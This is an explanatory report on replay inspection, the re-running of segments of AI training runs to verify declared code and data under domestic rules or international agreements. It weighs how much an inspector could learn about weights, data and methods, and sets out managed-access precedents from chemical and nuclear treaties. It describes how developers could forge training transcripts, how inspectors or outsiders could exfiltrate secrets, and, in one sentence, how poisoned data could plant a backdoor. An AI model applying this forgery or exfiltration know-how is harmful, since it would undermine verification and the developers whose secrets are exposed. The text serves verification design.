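# Protecting Model Weights, Training Data and Methods When Inspectors Replay AI Training Runs

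## What is replay inspection, and why does it put secrets at risk?

Replay inspection is a proposed method for checking how a developer trained an AI model. The developer declares the code, the data and the model's state at intervals during training. An inspector then re-runs part of the training on separate computers and compares the result with the declared one. A match is good evidence that this part of the training happened as described. But the inspector's re-run needs the model, the data and the training code, which are among developers' most closely guarded secrets. The developer may be a company that answers to a domestic regulator, or a state that has signed a treaty with its rivals. Under a treaty, the inspector may even work for a rival government that the developer is trying to keep these secrets from.

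### What a training run consists of

A neural network is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them. The training program runs a small portion of the data (a batch) through the model, measures how wrong the predictions are, and calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the error. It then moves each weight slightly in that direction. This whole process is one gradient step. A large run takes thousands or millions of these steps over weeks or months, using many specialized chips. Most training programs also keep running averages of past gradients for each weight, known as the optimizer state, which influence the next step. The developer periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the current weights and usually the optimizer state. A checkpoint of a large model can be terabytes in size.

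Each training step depends only on the state before it, the next batch and the settings. So anyone who holds a checkpoint, the batches that followed it and the code can continue the training and should arrive at the next checkpoint. This makes replay possible, but also dangerous for the developer. A gradient step runs data through the whole model, so re-running even one step requires the complete set of weights.

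### Why anyone would ask for proof

Training runs look much alike from outside. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, pointed out that training a model for public benefit and training one for crime use the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Sensors can give inspectors only limited help. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200, a data-center chip known as a GPU, and fitted a detector to the current it drew during permitted work. The detector caught all 188 scored episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among ordinary use of a model, with a median delay of three seconds. This is a strong result for a sensor that doesn't access secrets, though the test covered only one chip and a small model. The detector can show that training is happening, but not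 what the model is learning or from which data.

Many of the rules that governments might want concern that. Shavit's examples include a limit on total computation, a ban on training text that contains code for cyberattacks, a cap on the share of training steps that use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and a ceiling on how well the finished model may score on agreed tests. A domestic regulator could want to check that companies follow such rules. The need is greater between states. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same, since a state that holds back alone could end up at a disadvantage. They distinguish checking declared computing from searching for undeclared computing. Replay is a way to check declared computing, so it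 can expose a false account of a known run but will not find a hidden data center.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that three include re-running declared workloads and four include cryptographic proof of training. Interest in replay grew in July 2026, when leading figures at the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds such tools, responded with *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. One of the claims it lists as worth verifying is that training is following agreed code and data.

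### The protocol, step by step

Shavit's protocol adapts "proof-of-learning", a scheme that Hengrui Jia and colleagues published in 2021 to let people prove that a model they had trained was theirs.

During training, the developer stores a training transcript, which Shavit writes as T = {M, D, W}. M holds the code, settings and random seed needed to repeat the run. D is the training data in the exact order of use. W is the series of checkpoints W_0, W_k, W_2k and so on, saved every k steps.

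The developer then gives the inspector cryptographic hashes of all this, not the contents. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Nobody can feasibly produce a different file with the same fingerprint, or work back from the fingerprint to the file. Handing over the hashes therefore commits the developer to the transcript before the inspector has seen any of it. Shavit suggests that developers commit to the settings and the batches before training begins, when nobody can know which weights will come out, so that they cannot tailor a false history to fit the result. Reinforcement learning is now a standard part of training leading models, but there is no obvious way to extend this approach to cases where the model produces its own training data as it goes.

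A transcript could also be consistent but describe some other, innocent run, so it has to be tied to what the chips actually ran. In Shavit's design, the chips' built-in software copies the weights in memory at random moments and records a hash of each copy. The developer must later produce a transcript that accounts for every hash. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes using taps on the cables to hash all traffic that enters or leaves the data center.

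With the commitments in hand, the inspector picks which segments to check. For each one the developer supplies the real files to a cluster of computers that both sides trust, and the cluster confirms that they match the hashes. Starting from W_i, it performs k gradient steps on the declared batches and arrives at its own version of the next checkpoint, W′_(i+k). The segment passes if

‖W′_(i+k) − W_(i+k)‖ < ε

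where the left side is the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of numbers (subtract weight by weight, square, add up, take the root) and ε is a small tolerance. The inspector receives a verdict of pass or fail, and a fail leads to an investigation.

Re-running everything would take as much computation as the original training, so the inspector checks a sample. If a fraction p of the records is false, and each check of a false record exposes it, then n random checks catch at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. A developer who faked a tenth of the segments would have a 90 percent chance of being caught after 22 checks, however long the run was. Misreporting is much harder to detect when fewer records are false. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that it takes 3,200 checks to detect misreporting of 0.1 percent with 96 percent confidence. Even a little misreporting can matter,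 because a few poisoned data points may be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a chosen trigger sets off. But more checks also pass more checkpoints and data through the inspection, which further exposes the developer's secrets.

### Why the match is only approximate

The tolerance ε is needed because two honest runs of the same segment rarely produce exactly the same result. Computers round the result of nearly every arithmetic operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. In the common 32-bit format, adding 100,000,000 and −100,000,000 and then 1 gives 1. Adding −100,000,000 and 1 first makes the total 0, because the format cannot store −99,999,999 exactly and rounds it to −100,000,000. A GPU splits long sums across thousands of parallel lanes, and different chips combine the pieces in different orders. The resulting differences are tiny, but they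 can accumulate because each training step starts from the result of the previous one.

Whether a discrepancy is suspicious depends on its size relative to how far the weights moved. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) divides the distance between the replayed and declared checkpoints by their average distance from the starting checkpoint. If both have moved about 10 units and finish 0.1 apart, the error is 1 percent. The inspector still has to choose a cut-off loose enough to pass honest developers but tight enough to leave little room for forgery. *OVIG* (2026), which proposes comparing gradients as well as endpoints, warns that attackers can exploit permissive distance margins, and that this gets easier as segments grow longer. However, longer segments leave fewer checkpoints to store.

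Software can remove the noise altogether by forcing every sum into a fixed order on every kind of chip. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) used such software in *OPEN-1B* to train a language model of 1.6 billion weights. Anyone can now replay any step of that run on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU or an Apple computer and expect the same result to the last bit, so ε is zero. Reproducible training cost about five times as much as a well-optimized conventional setup. Better engineering might lower that factor, but at present it is hard to imagine a frontier developer accepting it willingly.

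OPEN-1B is probably the best demonstration so far that replay can work on a complete training run, but it had no secrets to protect because its makers published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps.

### Two demands that pull against each other

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a proposal for verification between rival states, sets out two requirements. The inspector has to trust the replay environment to report accurately in an agreed format, and the developer has to trust it to reveal nothing more. Either requirement is fairly easy to meet alone. If the developer runs the replay in its own building on its own machines, the secrets are about as safe as before, but those machines could display "pass" regardless of what they computed. If the inspector runs it, the verdict is sound, but the machines could copy the weights during the replay.

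Much of the technical work has focused on whether developers report their training honestly. Choi and colleagues assume an inspector who may see the weights and data and will keep them safe, and they leave confidentiality to future work. To catch fakes without much re-running, they rely on a model's tendency to fit data unusually well just after seeing it. A checkpoint should therefore show a temporary jump in performance on the batches that the developer says came immediately before it. This test takes little enough computation to apply to every segment, and their checks can add as little as 1.3 percent to the computation of the original run. But it needs checkpoints from the whole run and a sample of data from each segment, which gives the inspector wider access to secrets. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a scheme for customers who pay someone else to adapt a model, also reveals the selected model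 states and batches to whoever checks them. That may be acceptable between business partners. Shavit did treat confidentiality as a design constraint, and sketched a neutral, isolated cluster to meet it.

### Who might cheat, and who might steal

An inspector could use the access to steal the developer's secrets. Even if the inspecting body does not intend theft, one bribed employee or altered device would be enough. The developer may never learn of the loss, because the inspector can steal and still return a correct verdict. The developer also could not undo the theft. Shavit notes that once a model exists, people can copy its weights undetectably and run it on consumer hardware.

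The developer could cheat. Shavit assumes what cryptographers call a covert adversary, one that would gain by breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. The inspector can therefore deter the developer with a good chance of detection, and can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt. But Shavit also allows that the developer might use more computation on the forgery than on the original run. Choi and colleagues list the main forms a forgery could take. The developer might train on extra data and leave them out of the transcript, or declare data that it never used. It might present two checkpoints as consecutive when no training connects them. Or it might construct a different history that ends in the same weights, most crudely by claiming that the finished model was the random starting point. Choi and colleagues prevent that last deception by deriving the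 starting weights from a seed that the data determine. Limits on what the inspector may see also help a developer cheat, because they give people fewer chances to notice something odd.

Outsiders, such as a third country's intelligence service or a criminal group, might also break in through the inspection. Replay puts secrets on more machines and within reach of more people, and an outsider needs to compromise only the weakest of these. Shavit wants the system to withstand government hacking groups that attack hardware, software and supply chains. The developer and the inspector largely share an interest in preventing a break-in, because the developer would have its model stolen and the inspector would probably lose the developer's cooperation.

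### How far replay had come by late 2026

By late 2026, engineers had built parts of a replay inspection system but not the whole. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), an April feasibility survey, rates proof of training by replay as still needing research and development. Cankaya and colleagues have written a design specification for their traffic-hashing device, and they think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model from it within months. They do not cover the confidential replay facility.

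Amodo is building a pilot recomputation system on a rack of H200s. It combines network taps with DiFR, which checks a model's outputs by recomputing them, so it starts with the use of models rather than their training. The firm is also working on components, and its post *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, describes experiments in proving that a machine has erased everything it held. Based on tests on H200s, the post estimates that wiping the working memory of one unit of a newer NVIDIA system, the GB200, would take 43 minutes. With the disks included, the wipe could take more than 24 hours.

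The startup Lucid Computing is preparing to test AI verification under attack. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes two servers with eight H100 GPUs each, inside a government-funded research institute. The institute decides independently how to attack the system, and the results will be published whether or not they favor Lucid. The testbed will first cover where the chips are, how the operator uses them and which model they have loaded. Later, as part of an 18-month program, Lucid plans to add replay, with complete recomputation prototypes that red teams (hired attackers) can try to break. Lucid says that scaling from two servers to a hundred thousand chips is unsolved, and that the result is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". It also cites Amodo's progress report on the field, which grades the security of recomputation servers as not on track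 and red-teaming of recomputation as not started.

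## What does an inspector learn from re-running part of a training run?

An inspector who could read everything needed to replay one segment would have a working copy of the model, a sample of its training data and most of the instructions for building a similar model. Donaghy and colleagues published these materials for OPEN-1B, so readers can see what they include.

### The checkpoint and the optimizer state

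The starting checkpoint is a complete model. A thief who also had the code could run it the same day, adapt it to new tasks or search it for weaknesses. A fragment is much less useful. Developers divide a large model among many chips, and Shavit points out that one chip's share of the weights is useless to an inspector who lacks the rest, but replay requires all the weights.

The optimizer state usually comes from some version of Adam, a standard training algorithm that keeps two running averages for each weight. If g is the latest gradient for that weight, Adam updates them as

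m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

and then moves the weight by about −η·m/√v, where η is the learning rate. OPEN-1B used β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, so m mostly reflects the last 10 or so steps and v the last 20. With these averages, a thief could continue the training exactly as the developer would have. Without them, the thief could start the averages at zero and rebuild them within perhaps a hundred steps. The optimizer state is therefore probably the least valuable part of a checkpoint, even though it is the largest.

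### The training data

Each batch is a list of numbers called tokens, which stand for words or pieces of words. Anyone with a batch and the tokenizer, the program that converts between text and tokens, can read the original documents.

An inspector who re-ran a hundred steps of OPEN-1B's training would see about 0.1 percent of the run. A hundred steps of fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to particular tasks, could cover much of the dataset. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) note in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* that fine-tuning sets often have thousands to millions of examples and may take up less than 1 GB. These examples can be among the most expensive data a developer owns.

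Reproducing the order of the data can also reveal how the developer mixed its sources. OPEN-1B fixes the order with three random-number generators, which determine the source of the next document, the order of the files within each source and the order of the documents within each file. All three use the seed 42, from which an inspector can learn nothing without the underlying collection. But to resume in the middle of the run, the data loader also needs a short record of its position, including how many documents it has taken from each source so far. That record reveals the proportions of each kind of data, such as web text and code, without showing any documents. A developer could avoid this by supplying finished batches, but the inspector would then be less sure how the developer had assembled them.

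Even the tokenizer reveals something about the training data. Developers usually build one by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighboring symbols in a body of text, so the order of the merges reflects what was common in that text. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses the list of merges to estimate the proportions of different kinds of text, which often resemble those in the model's own training data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the tokenizer to test whether a developer trained on a particular dataset. Some commercial developers already publish their tokenizers, so an inspector would learn nothing new from seeing them in a replay.

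### The code and the settings

An inspector can learn much of the architecture, such as the number of layers and their width, from the dimensions of the weight matrices, and the rest from the code. In OPEN-1B, for example, only the code shows that most layers look back over just 512 tokens, while every fifth layer and the last one can look back over the whole passage. The code also shows that the loss function, which defines the error that training is meant to reduce, includes a small penalty that keeps the model's raw scores from growing too large.

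An inspector who is given the learning-rate formula to re-run one segment also learns the planned length of the whole run, because the formula includes the schedule's end point. OPEN-1B's learning rate, for example, rises to 0.00045 over 667 steps and then falls along a cosine curve, reaching a tenth of its peak at 400 billion tokens. The developer could instead supply only the learning-rate values for the chosen segments, but an inspector might be able to fit the curve from a few values in well-separated segments.

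Developers may also have written their own kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on a chip. Fast kernels can save a lot of computing time, and they are hard to write. Donaghy and colleagues let anyone run their library of reproducible kernels, but still describe it as proprietary. A developer can give inspectors compiled kernels without the readable source code. This makes it slower to learn how the kernels work, though a skilled team could probably work out the important parts.

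### What exact reproduction adds

A replay that must match to the last bit needs more details than one that tolerates small differences. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, worked out which ones matter when people use a finished model. With unmodified software on NVIDIA chips, repeated runs gave identical results as long as the conditions stayed the same. The exceptions came from kernels in which parallel parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they happen to finish. Otherwise, an inspector can reproduce the output exactly with five pieces of information:

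- the model of chip
- the exact weights, in the number format used
- how the developer divided the work among chips
- the software versions and any custom kernels
- the batch size, meaning how many inputs the chips processed together at each pass

Each of these can change the order in which the chips add numbers, or how they round them. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, also found that batch size, GPU count and GPU version can noticeably change a model's answers. In one of Cankaya's comparisons, switching between two versions of NVIDIA's software changed the model's internal values by 1 to 5 percent.

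The inspector doesn't need to own the chips used in the original run. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor, and its results matched the GPUs' exactly. But the inspector has to tell the program which GPU to imitate. A state under export controls may not want to disclose which chips it has, and withholding this might not keep it secret. Rounding errors depend on the chip and software version, so an inspector with the inputs and outputs could try different combinations until one matched.

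Exact replay of training can directly reveal the size of the cluster. The audit program for OPEN-1B has to add up the gradients in the original order, so it takes as inputs the number of GPUs, how they were grouped into machines, and how many small batches each GPU processed per step. Anyone who replays a step learns that the run used 48 GPUs in six machines. Some common kernels still add numbers in an unpredictable order when calculating gradients. Cankaya did not test this part of training but reports that leading developers already prefer predictable alternatives.

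Developers can avoid some of these disclosures by choosing suitable kernels. "Batch-invariant" kernels give the same result for an input regardless of how many others the chips process with it, so the developer need not reveal the batch size. But the inspector then cannot tell from the output whether the developer added undeclared work to the batch. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could instead require kernels whose output depends on whatever the inspector wants to check.

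Approximate replay can spare the developer from disclosing some of these details. *OVIG* sets its cut-off by comparing honest runs on ten kinds of GPU, so the inspector can use a different chip without imitating the original. This protects only a small part of what the developer hands over, which still includes the trained weights at both ends of each checked interval, the optimizer state and the replay settings. OVIG also offers no data privacy once a check begins.

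### How large the secrets are

A model with one trillion weights takes up 2 TB at 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, the figure that Morris and colleagues give. A common way of using Adam adds a more precise 32-bit copy of each weight and two 32-bit averages, which take another 12 bytes per weight, or 12 TB. Some developers omit the extra copy, as Donaghy and colleagues did, and would add only 8 TB.

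The data for one segment are far smaller. OPEN-1B's largest batches held 9.4 million tokens each, so a hundred of them take up 3.8 GB at four bytes per token.

| Item | Approximate size | What a thief gains |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 TB | A working model |
| Further training state | 12 TB | The ability to continue training exactly |
| Tokens for 100 steps | 4 GB | A sample of the data and its proportions |
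| Training code and kernels | Megabytes | The architecture and methods |
| One decisive method | Kilobytes or less | An improvement to future models |

At one megabit per second, the 2 TB of weights would take about 185 days to transmit, while four kilobytes of notes on a method would take about 0.03 seconds. A limit on how fast information can leave a building therefore protects weights much more than methods. However, the weights' size doesn't protect them from someone who can carry storage out of the building, because 2 TB fits on a pocket-sized drive.

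OPEN-1B's development included a good example of how small a valuable method can be. To save time, the model did most of its arithmetic with 8-bit integers. This requires a step size for each group of weights, which is the gap between one representable value and the next. The standard technique lets training adjust the step sizes along with the weights. After about 2,000 steps, the gradients in the first part of the model became enormous. The team ruled out the attention kernel, the data order, the learning rate and other suspects one at a time, and eventually found that the step sizes had drifted until they exceeded the weights themselves. The solution was to stop training the step size s and recalculate it at every step:

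s = 2 × mean(|w|) / √q

where w stands for the weights in the group and q is the largest value on the integer scale. This made each training step about 2 percent slower. Giving up the 8-bit arithmetic, which was the alternative, would have made each step about 70 percent slower and stretched 28 days of training to roughly 46.

Donaghy and colleagues published this solution, but a commercial developer might have kept it secret. An inspector who saw that line of code could memorize it, and a search at the exit wouldn't detect that. The inspector would still have to recognize which of many thousands of lines mattered, and couldn't learn why from the code alone. But a successful developer's use of a method is good evidence that it works, and a rival who learned of it could skip the failed experiments that led to it.

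### What partial views reveal

An inspector who sees only a small part of the training data may still learn its general composition. A typical OPEN-1B batch held 4.7 million tokens, or about 3,500 documents, and about 8 percent of the documents in the collection were code. The standard error of a share p estimated from n random documents is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 0.005 here. An inspector who read one randomly chosen batch could estimate the share of code to within about one percentage point. With only 100 documents, the margin would be more than five points. The inspector could also compare batches from different times to see whether the developer had changed the data mix during the run.

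An inspector could learn some of this from the weights even without seeing any data. In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small language models on known mixtures of text, then tried to recover the proportions from the weights before and after. For each model, they built 15 intermediate versions between the original and the fine-tuned one, and measured how strongly sample texts of each kind would push the model in the direction it had moved. Kinds of text that push harder probably made up more of the training data. The average error in each share was 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, compared with 15.4 for assuming equal shares. These were old, small models, and anyone using the method must know the possible kinds of text in advance, so it is hard to say how well it would work on a short segment of a frontier run.

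A thief might not need the original data. Morris and colleagues also start from the weights before and after fine-tuning, and look for public texts that would move the model in the same direction. On a task of sorting news stories, a model trained on the texts they found was right 80 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for the original data and about 65 percent for randomly chosen texts. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) concludes that weights contain more information about training data than earlier methods had revealed. A thief may not need the weights to estimate the proportions of different kinds of training data, because *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, describes a way to do so from the text that a model generates.

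The distance between two checkpoints reveals information about the learning rate, η. Because Adam divides m by √v, the size of its steps depends little on the size of the gradients. If a weight's gradients stay about the same from step to step, m/√v is close to 1 or −1, and the weight moves by about η. In a model with N weights, one step therefore covers a distance of at most about η√N, so dividing that distance by √N gives a rough lower estimate of η. Over k steps, some of the movements cancel out, so the total distance may be from about √k to k times the length of one step. One measurement would give only a rough figure, but measurements from across the run would show the learning rate rising and falling. A replay facility that reported distances along with its verdict could therefore reveal a setting that the inspector was not supposed to see.

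Hashes hide what is in a file, but an inspector can still see how many the developer sends and when. If the OPEN-1B team had sent an inspector a hash after every 100 steps, the inspector would have received about 810 of them and could have worked out the length of the run. The hashes would have arrived roughly every 47 minutes for most of the run and every 79 minutes near the end, after the team doubled the batch size. Gaps would have shown when training stopped for repairs. Sending hashes in bundles of fixed size at fixed times would hide most of this.

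An inspector could also use the time per step to estimate the size of the cluster. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, and training takes about three times as many. This gives

chips ≈ 6 × weights × tokens per step / (seconds per step × operations per second per chip × utilization)

where utilization is the fraction of a chip's capacity that does useful work. The inspector can get the number of weights from the size of the checkpoint file. For OPEN-1B, with 28 seconds per step and a utilization of 40 percent, which conventional software reached on a single machine, the formula gives about four GPUs. The real number was 48, mainly because the reproducible software had a utilization of only about 5 percent. An estimate for a frontier developer would probably be much closer, since few could afford to waste that much capacity.

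### Early, middle and final checkpoints

The weights are random numbers at the start of training, so stealing them then would be pointless, but they become useful quickly. Donaghy and colleagues measured OPEN-1B's loss, which is its error in predicting text it had not trained on. Loss fell from 6.59 to 3.09 in the first 10 billion tokens, to 2.63 by the halfway point and to 2.58 at the end. On this measure, the model had made about 99 percent of its total improvement by the halfway point. That exaggerates how good it was, because small differences in loss late in training can matter a lot for difficult tasks. But a thief with enough chips who stole the halfway weights could finish the training and pay for only half of it.

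After the final checkpoint of this first stage, developers train the model further to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools. The last checkpoint from this later training is usually the most valuable one, because a thief can use it immediately.

A developer might therefore ask inspectors to replay only early segments. This would protect the weights fairly well but do little to protect the methods, because an early segment uses much of the same code, architecture and settings as a late one. It would also leave most of the run unchecked.

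### Are the weights or the methods worth more?

There is little public evidence on how often people steal the weights of leading models. One of the best-known leaks came through authorized access. In 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. This is worrying for replay inspection because it would also give outsiders authorized access.

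Stolen weights lose value as other models catch up. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers think China's embrace of open-weight models, which anyone can download, is closing the capability gap with the United States. If a thief could download a nearly equivalent model for free, the stolen one would be worth only the difference between them, which may be a few months of progress.

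Methods can spread quickly too. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) recounts that the company Thinking Machines Lab published batch-invariant kernels in September 2025, and that its first version slowed models down considerably. By April 2026, according to Cankaya, the Chinese developer DeepSeek was using such kernels in its V4 models and reported minimal overhead. DeepSeek may have developed its version independently, and an idea that its inventors publish and explain should spread faster than a stolen one. Still, the technique went from a slow demonstration to use in a leading model in only seven months.

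A good method can improve every model that a developer trains afterward, so it may stay useful long after a particular set of weights is obsolete. But methods already leak through published papers and employees who change jobs, so an inspection might only hasten a loss that would have happened anyway. Which theft does more harm depends largely on the thief. A criminal group that could never afford to train a frontier model would gain most from the weights, while a rival state with large clusters of its own would probably gain more from the methods.

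## How can inspectors work on site without seeing everything?

Arms inspectors often have to enter places that hold secrets unrelated to the inspection, such as military bases and commercial chemical plants. States usually handle this with managed access, which sets agreed limits on what inspectors may see, touch, record and take away. Most of the rules for chemical and nuclear inspections could also apply to a replay visit. But these rules protect objects much better than ideas, and states have never used the most ambitious of them.

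### What the treaties allow

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has the most detailed rules. A member state that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection of any site on the other's territory. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends the team, which cannot include citizens of either state. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country. The host may then take up to 108 hours to let the team into the site, and it can end the inspection after 84 hours.

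Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host may protect anything on site that is unrelated to chemical weapons. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and switch off displays. It may limit sample analysis to checking for the chemicals the Convention lists, so that inspectors don't learn what else the plant makes. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. It may also ask for random selective access, in which inspectors choose a certain number of buildings, or rooms within a building, and see only those.

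A host that hides something must still make "every reasonable effort" to show that what it hid is unrelated to the suspected violation. For example, it might lift part of a shroud or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. Inspectors must assess in their report how much access they had and whether it was enough, so the report will record whether the host hid too much.

Under the Convention's Confidentiality Annex, the OPCW may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and its staff sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. The OPCW must give a state 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to handle that state's confidential information. If an employee leaks confidential information, the head of the OPCW can waive the person's immunity from prosecution, but the organization is not liable. States may take any measures they think necessary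 to protect confidentiality, provided they still demonstrate compliance.

The Additional Protocol, a model agreement from 1997, gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) access beyond the places where a state has declared nuclear material. Under Article 7, a state can ask for managed access to prevent the spread of weapons-related knowledge, to meet safety or security requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. The article lists no methods for managing access, so the state and the agency have to negotiate them. Those methods must still allow the agency to obtain "credible assurance" that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The United States' version of the protocol also lets it exclude activities of direct national security significance. A similar exclusion in an AI agreement could remove the most important training runs from inspection.

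### How well the rules have worked

No state requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 28 years, so nobody knows how well its rules would work with a hostile host. The OPCW has carried out thousands of routine inspections at industrial sites under milder rules, and little public evidence suggests that its inspectors stole trade secrets. But most of those hosts cooperated, and the inspectors worked for an international body with no use for the secrets.

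Uranium enrichment is a closer comparison, because a centrifuge design is both a commercial secret and a step toward a bomb. In the early 1980s, countries with centrifuge plants agreed with the IAEA that inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls at short notice, a limited number of times a year and along agreed routes. In 2004, Brazil put up panels to hide the centrifuges at its Resende plant. After months of argument, Brazil and the agency agreed that inspectors could see the pipes and valves around the centrifuges but not the centrifuges. This worked because inspectors needed to know where the uranium went, and they could tell that from the piping. Replay may not allow the same separation, since the code that might break a rule can also contain a secret.

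Iran negotiated an even more restrictive arrangement in 2015 for Parchin, a military site where the IAEA suspected past work related to nuclear weapons. Iranian staff took the samples while the agency monitored them by camera. The IAEA was satisfied that the samples were authentic, although critics objected that the suspect was collecting the evidence. The agency concluded that the samples did not support Iran's account of the building's past use. A host's staff can therefore handle evidence without controlling the result, if inspectors can check each step.

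Weapons inspections in Iraq led to a serious breach of trust. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a commission called UNSCOM to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent it most of its inspectors and much of its equipment. Iraq was hiding evidence, so UNSCOM began to intercept the radio traffic of security units it suspected of moving the evidence. In 1999, the *Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had also used UNSCOM as cover for its own spying, hiding antennas in the commission's remote-camera system without UNSCOM's knowledge to listen to Iraqi military communications.

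By then the inspectors had left, before the American and British bombing in December 1998, and Iraq never let UNSCOM return. The Security Council replaced it with UNMOVIC, which employed its inspectors directly instead of borrowing them from governments. That change addressed divided loyalties among the staff, but it would not by itself have prevented the spying, which relied on equipment that the inspectors had a legitimate reason to install.

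Concerns about commercial secrecy also helped defeat a proposed inspection system for biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no such system, and its members spent 1995 to 2001 negotiating a protocol to add one. The draft included managed access, and trial visits held by Britain and other countries had suggested that it could protect companies. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the negotiations collapsed. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and "would put national security and confidential business information at risk".

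The importance of the commercial objection is hard to judge, because the United States also wanted to protect its biodefense work. But drug companies reasonably worried that a microbe they had spent years developing could leave the building on a swab, and that a competitor could then grow it. A training method would be just as easy to take off site and even easier to reproduce.

### Choosing the inspectors

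Under the chemical weapons rules, the OPCW circulates a list of inspectors in advance, and each state has 30 days to object to any of them. A state cannot object after it receives notice of an inspection, because it could otherwise block the visit by rejecting everyone. States can still weaken inspections by rejecting experienced inspectors. In 2023, Iran barred several IAEA inspectors, about a third of the most experienced group for that country, according to the agency. An AI agreement could limit each side to a few rejections per year.

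The nationality rule would be harder to copy. If the United States and China inspected each other, barring Americans and Chinese from the teams would exclude a large share of the people who understand frontier training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by these two countries that would support each one's independent efforts to check the other. Inspectors would initially have ongoing physical access to chips, and the paper lists leaks of sensitive information among the plan's risks.

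### A replay visit, hour by hour

Nobody has carried out a replay visit under managed access. One modeled on the chemical weapons rules might involve four inspectors, each with an escort, and last 84 hours. If the chosen segment took the developer one hour on 10,000 chips, a replay facility with 500 similar chips would need about 20 hours to repeat it, which leaves time for a second attempt.

| Hours | What happens | Who operates the machines | What the inspectors see |
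|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Guards search the inspectors, the developer briefs them, and they draw segments by lot | Nobody | A site plan and numbered hashes |
| 3–6 | The developer loads the files and the facility checks the hashes | Developer's staff | Each command, and "match" or "no match" |
| 6–26 | The replay runs | Nobody | An indicator that it is still running |
| 26 | The facility reports the verdict | Nobody | Pass or fail |
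| 26–50 | The two sides deal with any dispute, if necessary by repeating the replay | Developer's staff | Whatever both sides agree to |
| 50–54 | Both sides review the notes | Nobody | Their own notes |
| 54–84 | The developer erases the machines | Developer's staff | Evidence that the erasure worked |

The delay before entry would matter less than at a chemical plant, where a host could use 108 hours to clean up a laboratory. A developer that had already handed over its hashes could not rewrite its transcript in that time. The developer could still remove undeclared equipment, so inspectors might want to watch the exits while they waited, as the Convention allows.

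The inspectors would bring no electronics of their own. Guards would collect phones, watches and glasses that might contain cameras, and the two sides would have to agree in advance on medical devices such as hearing aids. Courts impose similar restrictions on experts who inspect AI training data for lawsuits. Any measuring equipment would need a separate procedure because it could contain hidden components, as UNSCOM's cameras did.

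The developer's staff would type the commands. The Convention has a precedent for this, because inspectors who want a photograph ask the host to take it. An inspector would check each command against a script that both sides had approved. This would stop inspectors from copying files, but it would not protect them from a machine that displays one thing and does another.

The screens would leave out much of what engineers normally watch during training, including the loss and the time for each step. The loss would reveal how well the method works, and the step time could help an inspector work out the model's size or the efficiency of the code. A single indicator light would be enough unless something went wrong.

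Inspectors would take notes in notebooks with numbered pages, supplied by the developer. Before leaving, they would review every page with the developer's security staff. OPCW inspectors similarly have to give the host their preliminary findings, with a list of everything they want to take away, within 24 hours of finishing. If the developer objected to a page, the two sides could seal it in an envelope and leave it on site until a joint body ruled on it. The developer should not be able to destroy the page, because it might be evidence of cheating. Free-form notes are risky even after review, because a page of text holds two or three kilobytes and an inspector could hide a message in the choice of words. A form with boxes to tick would be much safer.

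If the replay failed, the inspectors would first check for a faulty chip or a wrong software version, then ask for a repeat. After a second failure, the developer would have to offer another way to settle the question, such as replaying the neighboring segments or showing one inspector a particular piece of code. If that didn't work, the inspectors would report the failure and any access they lacked, and leave the political bodies to decide what it meant. Under the Convention, such reports go to an Executive Council of 41 states. In the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, the council would at first consist of the United States and China, so no neutral majority could settle a dispute between them.

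### Checking the code against the rules

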